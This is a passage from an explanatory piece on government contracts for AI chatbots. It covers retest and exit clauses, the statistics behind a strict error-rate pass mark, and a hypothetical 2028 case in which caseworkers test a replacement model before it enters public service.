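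> 4. Retest: A changed chatbot must pass before the public uses it, and the old version stays in service until then. After an urgent repair, the test must follow within 15 days. The Office may also repeat the test at any time.
> 5. Exit: If no version is available that has passed the test, the Office may suspend the service and pays nothing during the suspension. After 30 days it may end the contract. The supplier must then hand over the Office's data, the chatbot's instructions and the test records in an open format, delete its own copies and document the deletion.

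The pass mark is stricter than the 2 per cent limit because a chatbot can, by chance, make fewer errors in a sample than its overall rate would suggest. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 2 per cent would pass a single test about 4 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent about 79 per cent of the time. With two attempts, the chances rise to about 7 and 96 per cent. A second attempt helps a good chatbot much more than a bad one, but with unlimited attempts almost any chatbot would eventually pass.

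On 1 March 2028, the developer announces that it will retire the chatbot's model on 1 May. The supplier tells the Office on 3 March and proposes the developer's newest model as a replacement. On 13 March it gives the Office access to the new version, while the public keeps using the old one. Marking 1,000 answers at three minutes each takes 50 hours, so two caseworkers finish within the week.

They find 23 serious errors. The new model writes more clearly than the old one, but it answers complicated questions about divorce and pensions that the old one passed to a caseworker, and it often gets them wrong. Under a contract that accepted upgrades automatically, the Office might have learned this from complaints months later.

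The supplier rewrites the instructions so that the chatbot passes those questions on again. In the first week of April the caseworkers mark 1,000 new enquiries and find nine serious errors. The new version passes the test and goes into service on 10 April, three weeks before the old model is withdrawn.

If it had failed again, the supplier could have submitted a different developer's model, but it would have had only about three weeks to prepare one. If no version had passed, the Office could have suspended the service on 1 May, stopped paying and left the contract from 31 May. Leaving is realistic only if callers can reach a person in the meantime, so the Office needs some spare staff or a second supplier. It also needs the old instructions and test records, because a new supplier would otherwise have to rediscover the problem with divorce cases.

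Suppliers would probably object to paragraph 5, since they can't stop a developer from retiring a model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised the same objection to the June draft, arguing that contractors can be responsible only for matters within their control. But a supplier chooses which model to build on and can test a second model before needing it. The clause stops payment without adding damages, which splits the loss between the supplier and the Office. The supplier will still charge more for that risk, and a small company may decide not to bid.
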